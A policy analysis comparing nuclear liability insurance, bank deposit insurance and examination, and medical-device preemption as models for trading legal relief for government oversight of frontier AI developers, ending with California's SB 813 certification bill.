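There is little historical evidence that the government traded liability protection for oversight. The 1954 law that opened the industry to private companies already gave the government power to license and inspect reactors. Congress added the liability cap three years later, and permanent resident inspectors followed two decades after that. The NRC said it started the inspector programme to know more about conditions at the plants, check the companies' work independently and respond better to incidents, none of which concerns liability.

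The penalties are separate too. A utility that shut out an inspector would risk fines and the loss of its licence, but it would keep the liability cap for as long as the plant operated. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC kept the reactor closed for two years, but FirstEnergy never lost its liability protection. Inspectors would also keep their right to enter if Congress repealed the cap.

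The liability cap and inspection are linked more loosely, through licensing. A company can get the cap only by running a licensed plant, and the licence requires inspection. The Supreme Court also relied on the strictness of licensing when it upheld the cap. Strong regulation therefore helped to justify the cap, but the government did not grant the cap in exchange for it.

Price-Anderson comes closer to an exchange for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The government covers their entire liability, currently up to $16.6 billion per accident, and the same law lets the department fine them for breaking safety rules. But the contractors work for the government at its own facilities, so the department would have considerable control over them anyway.

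No federal statute requires a licence to train a frontier AI model, so a legislature that copied only the nuclear liability cap would leave out the licensing power that gets inspectors into plants. If it also required a licence, it could demand access without offering relief in return, although relief might still help to win votes for the law. It could instead make access a condition of relief, but the nuclear case provides no evidence on whether that would work. Developers also have a weaker claim to relief than the nuclear industry had in 1957, because they have built their businesses without a liability cap, whereas utilities could credibly refuse to build reactors without one.

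### A nuclear-style insurance pool for AI

Price-Anderson is more useful to AI policy as a model of insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, even if it had not been careless, and it would have to carry insurance. If the definition covered attacks on industrial controls, Maria Reyes, the injured warehouse worker, would not have to prove that the developer had skipped a safety test. Otherwise, she would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

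Bankruptcy already limits how much a developer can pay in damages. A liability cap set well above the developer's wealth and backed by compulsory insurance could therefore provide more money for victims than unlimited liability would, but only if insurers will sell that much cover.

Trout also expects insurers to act as inspectors. The risks of AI are so large that insurers would probably have to form a single pool, as they did for nuclear liability, and a pool that bears every loss has good reason to study the dangers and check on its customers. The nuclear pool regularly sends engineers to inspect plants, which is the clearest way the liability system itself gives outsiders access. A separate industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects plants. It once got a utility's top executives removed by sharing ignored warnings with the company's board and the NRC. But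 that power depended partly on the threat of government action, and Trout does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

Other proposals add a role for government. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that private companies cover the first layers of loss and the government covers the excess, in return for security or transparency requirements. This would trade relief for oversight. The paper cites Price-Anderson as having such a government layer, but for large reactors Congress now promises only to consider what to do about the excess. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would have the government charge developers fees based on their risks and spend the money on research to reduce those risks. Such fees could address what *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls charity hazard. A developer that expects the government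 to rescue it after a disaster has less reason to buy insurance or take precautions, and a fee would make it pay for that protection in advance.

*Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, though this doesn't make insurance impossible, since they had no record of reactor disasters in 1957 either. For reactors, however, engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail and work out which combinations of failures would cause a meltdown. They have no comparable way to calculate the chance that an AI agent will escape from a test, or that a criminal will find a new use for a model.

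A reactor also stays in one place, so the NRC can post two inspectors at a plant, and investigators can usually trace a radiation release to its source. An AI model is a set of files that can run in several data centres at once and that a thief could copy. Inspectors would need to follow it through computer systems and logs, and a victim might struggle to prove which company's model caused the harm. The trigger for payment could also be contentious. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

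The last difficulty is that there are few frontier developers. After a $10 billion nuclear accident, the industry would owe $9.5 billion beyond the private insurance, or $100 million per reactor. Five AI developers splitting that amount would owe $1.9 billion each, and the careful ones would be paying for a direct competitor's mistake. The charge might bankrupt smaller developers. A pool that small would probably need either a low cap or government money, and the government could deny coverage to any developer that kept government inspectors out.

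## Banking: deposit insurance and on-site examination

Banking is the closest American precedent for giving companies public protection in exchange for government access. The federal government has guaranteed bank deposits since the 1930s, and insured banks pay premiums, meet capital requirements and open their records to examiners. Unlike a reactor owner, a bank can lose its protection if it operates unsafely.

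### What banks get and what they pay

A bank lends out or invests most of the money its customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. If enough customers fear that it will fail, their withdrawals can make it fail even when its loans are sound. Thousands of American banks closed in the early 1930s, and Congress responded with the Banking Act of 1933, which created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC now generally covers each depositor for up to $250,000 per bank, from a fund that banks pay premiums into.

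Insured depositors have little reason to rush to withdraw their money at the first bad news, or to demand higher interest from a riskier bank. The guarantee therefore gives a bank cheap and stable funding whether or not anything goes wrong.

Federal examiners had inspected nationally chartered banks since the 1860s, long before federal deposit insurance existed. But many state-chartered banks had never been subject to federal examination, and thousands of them accepted FDIC inspection as a condition of getting insurance.

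### Betting with guaranteed deposits

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take more risk because somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose a bank's owners put in $5 million and its customers deposit $95 million, which is fully insured and earns no interest. The bank can make safe loans that will certainly repay $103 million, or it can gamble on a property scheme with an even chance of repaying $120 million or $70 million.

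| Invented figures, in $ million | Safe loans | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's loans repay | 103 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| Depositors receive | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Owners keep | 8 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| The insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

The gamble loses money on average, but the owners prefer it because they keep the gains and the insurer covers most of the losses. Uninsured depositors who understood the gamble would refuse these terms. They would get only $70 million if it failed, so they would need $120 million if it succeeded to break even, which would leave the owners with nothing.

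A premium that reflected the risk would have the same effect. If the insurer charged the owners $12.5 million for the gamble and nothing for the safe loans, they would choose the safe loans. Capital rules instead make owners risk more of their own money. If the owners had to supply $30 million of the $100 million, they would keep $25 million on average from the gamble and $33 million from the safe loans.

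The insurer can't set the right premium unless it knows what the bank is doing, so it needs examiners. The FDIC has charged riskier banks more since the 1990s, partly on the basis of examiners' ratings. But its highest rate in 2023 was about 42 cents a year per $100 of a bank's assets minus its equity, whereas a fair price for the hypothetical gamble would exceed $13. Premiums that low can't deter an extreme bet, so regulators rely heavily on capital rules and examination to prevent one.

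### How an examination works

Federal law lets examiners look into all of an insured bank's affairs and makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct them. Regulators must generally conduct a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks in good condition. At the largest banks, examiners work year-round, much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

The law keeps examination records secret, but the Federal Reserve (2023) made an exception after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the US central bank and supervised Silicon Valley Bank, along with many other banks. The documents it released show in unusual detail how examiners work.

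A team of examiners assigned to a large bank meets its managers regularly and reads the internal reports they use to run the business. The team also examines single subjects, such as liquidity, the bank's ability to find cash when customers want it. In some of these examinations, examiners ask several banks the same questions so that they can compare the banks. An AI inspector with equivalent powers could read a developer's incident logs and question the engineers who wrote them, as well as test the developer's models.

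Examiners summarise their judgment of a bank in a confidential rating called CAMELS. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each of these, and the bank overall, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The overall score is not an average, so one serious weakness can worsen it. A poor rating can raise a bank's premiums and restrict its expansion.

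When examiners want a bank to correct a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank doesn't comply, they can draw up an informal agreement with it. Beyond that, the law allows regulators to fine a bank, order it to stop an unsafe practice, or end its deposit insurance, as set out in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), by the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

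After the FDIC ends a bank's insurance, new deposits are uninsured, but existing deposits stay covered for six months to two years to protect customers who relied on the guarantee. Few banks that depend on ordinary savers could survive this, which makes the threat powerful but also makes regulators hesitate to carry it out.

### Whether examination makes banks safer

Examiners spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing banks that receive more and less supervision would mislead. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between the Fed's 12 districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention, and a bank may rank among the top five in one district when a bank of the same size elsewhere does not. An earlier version of the research, summarised by Liberty Street Economics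 (2016), estimated that the top-five banks received 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours.

Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks, which received more supervisory attention, had less risky loans and less volatile results, and were less sensitive to downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that additional supervision reduces risk at little cost to the bank. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because bank failures were too rare for the researchers to compare directly.

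The identity of the examiner matters too. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two rate the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often. The data covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

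Banks whose state examiners were more lenient than their federal ones were more likely to fall into severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the difference in leniency to the states' greater concern for their local economies and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the theory that examiners are lenient with banks in the hope of working for them. A state that hosts a frontier developer could face similar pressure, and a private certifier that depends on developers for its income would have an even stronger reason to be lenient.

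Studies across countries suggest that deposit insurance without good supervision can do harm. *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) examined 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have banking crises, particularly where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. However, countries may adopt insurance because their banks are already fragile, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

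Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, compared about 4,000 banks in 96 countries before and during the 2008 financial crisis. Banks in countries with generous deposit insurance were riskier in the years before the crisis but safer during it, and good supervision reduced the added risk in normal times. An AI bargain could similarly increase risk if the relief took effect immediately but competent inspectors arrived years later.

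### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. As these customers deposited money, its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose sharply in 2022. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

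Examiners saw much of this coming. They noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but issued no formal finding about it until November 2022. The Federal Reserve recorded a similar delay in other areas:

| Date | What examiners found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in preparing for large withdrawals | Issued six findings, but put off a downgrade |
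| May 2022 | Ineffective board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | Widespread management failings | Made their first downgrade since at least 2017, then began drafting an agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | $49 billion of client money withdrawn that year | Sent a memo to senior Fed officials |

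From July 2022 the bank also repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Its managers switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid some of the risk. The failures broke a Fed regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but examiners treated them as an operational matter.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The bank had 31 open findings from examiners, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had spent more than seven months preparing the agreement, which was still a draft.

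The Federal Reserve traced the delay partly to the bank's good ratings when it was smaller. A new supervisory team took over in 2021 and considered a downgrade that autumn, but decided it lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. Examiners also sought consensus with Fed headquarters before changing ratings. Staff said policymakers had pressed them since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021, supervisors dropped a planned agreement over the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

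Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. Stricter supervision began at $100 billion in assets, and senior officials did not want examiners to apply the higher standards early. AI bills that define frontier developers by computing power or revenue could create the same sudden transition, and inspectors could arrive only after a company has become dangerous.

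The Fed wrote this review of its own conduct in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight, so its explanation of the causes deserves some caution. But bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* points out that the Fed's inspector general had found the same pattern in 2011, with examiners often identifying risks but not acting in time.

The government then protected all the bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. That may have prevented runs elsewhere, but it gave large depositors less reason to watch their banks in future.

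### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since narrowed what examiners can demand. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve instructed its examiners, in a set of principles, to concentrate on material financial risks (Federal Reserve, 2025). Bank trade groups praised the principles, and the Fed's previous head of supervision criticised them (Sweet, 2025). Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) described plans to cut the Fed's supervision staff by roughly 30 per cent.

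The OCC and FDIC went further with a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. An examiner can now require a correction only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if an imprudent practice has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank decides whether to act on them.

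The failure of Silicon Valley Bank supports arguments both for and against the new rule. Only seven of the bank's 31 open findings fell under liquidity or interest-rate risk, the weaknesses that destroyed it, while many concerned computer security and data. That supports the view that examiners had spread their attention too widely. But they had also found those weaknesses, and the pressure to gather more proof had slowed them down. Opponents of the rule told the agencies that it would stop examiners from acting early, and the Fed's account of the failure makes that a serious objection.

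The Fed also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" with one deficient component out of three. Silicon Valley Bank had that result in August 2022, seven months before it failed. By June 2026, about 80 per cent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The rise is poor evidence that the banks became safer, because the test became easier.

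Other changes are under way. *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in September that up to 188 more community banks may move to the 18-month examination cycle. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin. On 4 December the FFIEC (2026), a council of banking regulators, completed the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. Its member agencies still have to adopt the revision.

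A similar narrowing would do more damage in AI oversight. Bank examiners can estimate how much a bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points. An AI inspector who found that a developer wasn't monitoring its agents properly might be unable to show that serious harm was likely until it had happened. A law that gives inspectors access should let them require developers to fix weak controls even when they can't show that serious harm is likely.

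### Whether AI relief could have the same force

A bank needs deposit insurance every day, and losing it could cut off the bank's funding within weeks. A liability shield matters to an AI developer mainly when somebody sues. The shield would save the hypothetical developer in the earlier valuation $120 million a year, but the developer could lose it and keep selling its models without interruption. Preemption works continuously, but a developer that lost it would have to comply with state laws, as developers do now.

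Government-backed liability insurance could give the government leverage over AI developers closer to what deposit insurance gives it over banks. If private insurers stopped covering AI, and business customers or lenders refused to deal with uninsured developers, a developer would need public cover to stay in business, and the government could threaten to withdraw it. Those conditions don't exist yet, since the leading developers have grown without public cover.

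Offering AI developers a benefit as valuable as deposit insurance would not guarantee effective oversight. Regulators never ended Silicon Valley Bank's insurance, and the milder agreement they were preparing came too late. An AI overseer would need smaller penalties that it could impose quickly, such as temporarily limiting a company's internal use of a particular model.

The government also has a financial reason to inspect banks, because the insurance fund pays when a bank fails. Under an AI liability shield without public insurance, Maria Reyes would bear the loss, and the agency overseeing the developer would pay nothing if it missed the warning signs. Public insurance for victims like her would give the government a financial stake in what its inspectors found.

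## Medical devices: federal approval and barred state lawsuits

Federal law protects some makers of medical devices from lawsuits, depending on how closely the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined the device. A company can usually defeat a claim that its heart valve was unsafely designed if the valve passed a full safety review, but companies usually can't defeat such claims about devices that passed only a quick comparison with an older product.

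### Two routes to market

Before 1976, companies could sell most new devices without federal approval. One was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s. A congressional report linked it to 16 deaths, and thousands of users sued. Some states began regulating devices themselves, and California required approval before sale. Congress responded by passing the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The US Supreme Court explained the law's history and how it works in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

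The act sorts devices into three classes by risk, from bandages in Class I to pacemakers and heart valves in Class III. A new Class III device ordinarily needs *premarket approval*. The maker must give the FDA every safety study it knows or should know of, a full description of the components, and details of the factory and its methods. The FDA can demand more data or refuse approval. It weighs benefits against risks, so it may approve a dangerous device if the alternatives are worse.

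The other route, *510(k) clearance*, requires the maker to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, pointed out that the FDA does this review no matter how unsafe the earlier device may be. The cost estimates below come from a 2010 survey of mostly young companies, which Rogers (2025) cites in *Regulating the Innovators*.

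| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA decides | Whether the device is reasonably safe and effective | Whether it is equivalent to an earlier device |
| Average review time (1987 figures) | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Devices authorised in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Average cost to the maker (2010 survey) | $75 million | $24 million |

After premarket approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing or label that would affect safety. It must also report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The FDA therefore sees much of what AI researchers call outside-the-box material, such as internal test results, but relies on the company to supply it.

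### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The 1976 act bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. That plainly blocks a state law requiring extra tests. Courts disagreed for years about whether it also blocks an injured patient's claim.

Lora Lohr sued the device maker Medtronic after her pacemaker failed in 1990. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her suit proceed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process by comparing it with an older one, without deciding that its design was safe, and the federal manufacturing and labelling rules applied to almost all devices. Her claim therefore did not conflict with any federal requirement specific to that pacemaker. But five justices also agreed that a negligence claim can count as a state "requirement", so other makers could still argue that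 federal requirements specific to their devices barred such claims.

Charles Riegel's case tested whether federal approval of a medical device bars state lawsuits over it. In 1996 his doctor inserted a Medtronic balloon catheter into a badly calcified artery, although the label advised against using it there. The doctor inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, above its limit of eight, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

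The Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Medtronic, whose catheter had premarket approval. The Court reasoned that approval imposes requirements on the particular device because the maker must build it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A verdict that the design was careless would add a different requirement. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA considers both. That argument works only if the FDA has weighed the device's benefits against its harms, so it does not extend to 510(k) devices.

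Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress wanted to protect patients and wrote the clause to control state approval systems like California's. She found no sign that Congress meant to end injury suits, even though the Dalkon Shield litigation was well known at the time. The act also gave patients no compensation to replace the damages they would lose. She would have let Medtronic use the FDA's approval as evidence that it had taken care, and let the jury decide how much weight to give that evidence.

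Justice Stevens accepted her account of the history but voted with the majority because of the clause's wording. Device makers thus gained much firmer protection 32 years after the act, without accepting any additional oversight. A clause in an AI bill aimed at state regulators could also end injury claims.

Prescription drugs show that deep review alone does not bar lawsuits. Ginsburg noted that drug approval is at least as rigorous as premarket approval for devices, yet courts had overwhelmingly let patients sue. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. Congress had also not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, as it had for devices, a difference the law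 firm Spilman highlights. Device makers have both the clause and deep review, and need both to block a claim.

### What patients can still claim

*Riegel* allows "parallel" claims, in which the maker broke a federal rule and state law imposes the same duty. Suppose the FDA approved a wire with insulation 0.2 millimetres thick, but the factory made the insulation only 0.1 millimetres thick. A patient injured by the wire could sue for careless manufacture, because the maker would be held only to what the FDA had already required.

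Patients can't sue over lies told to the FDA. About 5,000 people claimed injuries from bone screws, according to LSU Law's *Supreme Court Rejects State Law Fraud on the FDA Claim*. Plaintiffs alleged that a consultant had misled the FDA to get the screws onto the market. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim because punishing fraud on a federal agency is the federal government's job.

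Together, *Riegel* and *Buckman* leave patients what the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called a "narrow gap" for lawsuits (quoted by Bexis, 2010, a blogger who favours the defence side). A patient must allege a violation of federal law, and the duty to the patient must also exist independently in state law. Courts disagree about whether some claims meet both conditions. In *Stengel v. Medtronic*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that the company had failed to report problems to the FDA, treating it as a claim for breach of the state-law duty to warn. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event Reporting Process* says the decision considerably expanded patients' ability to sue.

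Even a valid parallel claim is hard to start. A patient must set out plausible facts before getting documents through discovery, but the device's detailed specifications are usually in a confidential FDA file. Many courts also refuse to presume from a recall that the maker broke federal rules, as Baird (2024) explains.

### The Sprint Fidelis heart leads

An implanted defibrillator sends a shock through a thin wire, called a lead, when the heart's rhythm becomes dangerous. Medtronic applied for FDA approval of one such lead in 1992. In June 2004 the FDA approved a newer lead, the Sprint Fidelis, as a supplement to the earlier approval. Two years later, some patients began receiving painful shocks they didn't need, and a physician in Minneapolis traced the problem to fractures in the Fidelis leads.

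The patients alleged that Medtronic then hid the scale of the problem, and the judge had to treat their allegations as true at that stage (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation*, 2009). According to the patients, Medtronic asked the FDA in May 2007 to approve design changes. It said the changes would make the lead more "robust" but did not say that leads were failing. The FDA approved the changes in July, while hospitals kept implanting the old version. In September Medtronic filed more than 120 reports of failures, which the patients said were late, and in October it recalled the lead. About 257,000 of the leads were still inside patients. MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009) reported that the fractures had led to at least five deaths.

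The judge nevertheless dismissed all 21 claims. The patients could not challenge the lead's design or the way Medtronic welded it, because the FDA had approved both. They also could not argue that Medtronic should have warned doctors sooner. Federal rules allowed the company to strengthen its warnings without prior approval but did not require it to, so a state duty to strengthen them would have been an additional requirement. Two months later, the same kind of freedom helped Levine win against Wyeth. The claim over late reports failed because only the government could enforce the reporting rules.

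A state judge dismissed more than 600 other suits that October and rejected the argument that the recall had cancelled the FDA's approval, according to Medtech Insight's *Judge Wields Pre-emption To Dismiss Medtronic Fidelis Claims*. Faegre Drinker's *Medtech Product Liability in 2010* (2011) reported that the courts had ended more than 8,000 claims. It also noted that Congress had seemed ready to reverse *Riegel* at the end of 2009, but Congress never did.

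Medtronic (2010) announced a $268 million settlement the day before the Eighth Circuit upheld the federal dismissal. The company did not admit liability. Patients had to repay Medicare, Medicaid and other insurers out of their shares, and Medtronic paid nothing beyond the settlement for the patients' lawyers. No court decided whether the company had concealed the failures.

The case exposes a weakness in *Riegel*. Courts deferred to the FDA's 2004 judgment, although by 2007 Medtronic had evidence that the FDA had lacked when it approved the lead. Ginsburg had noted that *Riegel* left open what should happen when a defect comes to light after approval, and in these patients' cases the lower courts decided that question in Medtronic's favour.

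### Whether protection changed safety

*Riegel* reduced litigation. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After the ruling, mass litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices.

Lawsuits appear to slow the introduction of new devices but also to make those devices safer. Galasso and Luo found that during mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40 per cent less likely in any year to apply to sell a new device in the same category. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended, and applications in other categories did not fall. Devices introduced during or after litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries. This suggests that barring lawsuits makes devices less safe, but Galasso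 and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so fewer reports may partly reflect fewer users.

The study also found that reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely only if the public could see them. The 5.8 million reports that the FDA collected in an unpublished database between 1999 and 2019 had no such effect. Secrecy can therefore protect a company from lawsuits even when no statute grants it immunity.

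*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals in high-risk device categories rose after *Riegel* relative to those in low-risk categories. Companies may have become less careful once they had protection, or they may have released useful but risky treatments that they had held back for fear of lawsuits. The second explanation is plausible because Galasso and Luo (2019) found that innovation in implants fell sharply when the suppliers of plastics for implants suddenly faced greater liability.

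Rogers studied the opposite trade, in which the FDA relaxed its review of some established device types by moving them from Class II to Class I. Serious incidents then fell, mainly at larger companies. Those companies had lost a legal defence based on regulatory compliance, and they risked more in court than small firms, which could escape large judgments through bankruptcy. This is good evidence that liability can sometimes replace review. But unlike frontier AI models, these were mature, lower-risk products that were known to fail in well-understood ways.

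There is little direct evidence on whether *Riegel* itself led to more injuries or recalls. Galasso and Luo used recalls only as a control when estimating the effects of litigation. Their results make it likely that the ruling reduced safety, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

### How deep an AI review would need to be

In *Riegel*, the FDA had judged the safety of the particular product, could have refused approval, and held the maker to the approved design. A law that only requires AI developers to publish safety plans includes none of these checks and resembles the general rules that failed to block Lohr's claim. An audit at the first level described by Brundage and colleagues, which involves a few weeks of black-box testing, would also be too shallow to justify preemption. So would a finding that a new model is no more dangerous than the previous one, if nobody properly reviewed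 the previous one. Bills in Congress that offer preemption in return for audits should meet the same standard.

A review comparable to premarket approval would cover the developer's training methods, safeguards, security and all internal test results, including unfavourable ones. Reviewers would need white-box access to the model and the power to refuse its release. Ten reviewers working 40-hour weeks could complete 1,200 hours of review in three weeks, so the hours are not the main obstacle, although an AI review might well take longer.

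Deciding what the model is for is harder, because the FDA judges a catheter under the conditions on its label, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Legislators could address this by limiting protection to the dangers that reviewers examined. Suppose Maria Reyes, the injured warehouse worker, sued over a model that reviewers had tested only for help with biological weapons. Her claim should proceed, because nobody had judged whether the safeguards against attacks on industrial controls were adequate. If reviewers had tested those safeguards thoroughly and accepted them, the developer would have a much better case for protection.

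Device law also generally requires a company to get the FDA's permission before testing a risky unapproved device on patients. An AI law that reviewed models only at release would have no equivalent check on testing, so it would not justify protecting a developer from claims over accidents in its own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Models that change every few weeks

The FDA took about seven months to approve the Sprint Fidelis. A developer that updated its model every three weeks would produce ten more versions in that time. Requiring full approval for each would either stop the updates or reduce the review to a formality. Automatically extending protection to every update would be worse, because the version that harmed Reyes might behave very differently from the one reviewers examined.

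The FDA has a partial solution for device updates. Since late 2022, it has had explicit authority to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. An AI regulator could do something similar. Suppose a reviewed model completes 10 of 100 test cyberattacks, and the regulator sets a limit of 15. An update that completes 13 would keep the developer's protection, but one that completes 22 would need a new review.

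The limit would have to stay fixed. If each version were allowed to complete two more attacks than the last, ten updates would take the model from 10 attacks to 30 without triggering a review. The regulator would also need to be able to repeat the developer's tests. It would have to treat changes to filters, instructions and permissions as updates too, since these can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

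The developer holds the logs, so it should have to prove in court which version the criminal used and that the approval covered that version. It should also have to show that it told the regulator about any serious flaw it discovered before the attack. Medtronic did not have to show anything similar to get the Sprint Fidelis claims dismissed.

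## California's SB 813: private certification and legal protection

A federal agency conducts the review that protects the maker of a heart valve from lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) would have let private organisations conduct an equivalent review for AI, and in its March 2025 version their certificate would have defeated almost any injury claim. Legislators then removed the protection in stages. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers very little help in court and doesn't require them to give outsiders access.

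### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their plan, the government sets targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can meet them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that misses its targets.

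Ball's plan and SB 813 kept the private regulators but let companies decide whether to hire one, and offered legal protection as an incentive to do so. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

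Competition among certifiers works well only if the government can tell careful certifiers from lax ones. In the earlier invented example, each day of delay to a release cost the developer $10 million, so a certifier that takes three days instead of eight saves it $50 million. If both certificates give the same protection in court, the developer has good reason to pick the quicker certifier, even if it checks less. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's targets to prevent this, but SB 813 set none. The Attorney General only had to judge whether a certifier's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", which the bill did not define.

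### What the certificate did in court

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, replaced the text of his previously unrelated bill, SB 813, with a proposal for private certification of AI developers. The amended bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), would have the Attorney General designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for three years at a time. MROs would certify that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

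Each MRO would have written its own plan for auditing developers, learning about incidents and deciding when an updated model needed a new certificate. The Attorney General could not have changed a plan. The bill gave MROs no right to enter a company or inspect unreleased models, so their access would have depended on their plans and on what developers would accept.

Writers on the bill call its legal benefit an immunity, an affirmative defence or a presumption of care. The March text created an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The defendant had to prove only that an MRO had certified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries", not that the defendant had followed the MRO's standards. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee fairly described the defence as "near total immunity".

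If the developer in Maria Reyes's case had held a certificate on the day of the attack, Reyes would have lost even if she had proved that the developer was reckless. A product-liability claim would have failed too, because the defence applied whatever the legal basis. Ball's narrower plan would not have protected a reckless developer.

The defence protected other companies as well as developers. The committee gave the example of a firm that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on public roads anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the firm nor the developer. But the defence probably would not have blocked a state suit over what a company had told the public, like part of California's case against OpenAI, because such a suit is not a claim for injury or property damage.

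### The arguments over the defence

The committee's main objection was that the defence would make companies less careful. Once certified, a developer would have little economic reason to look for dangers beyond those the certifier required it to address. A company using the model might even avoid investigating it, since a company could hardly intend harm from a danger it didn't know about.

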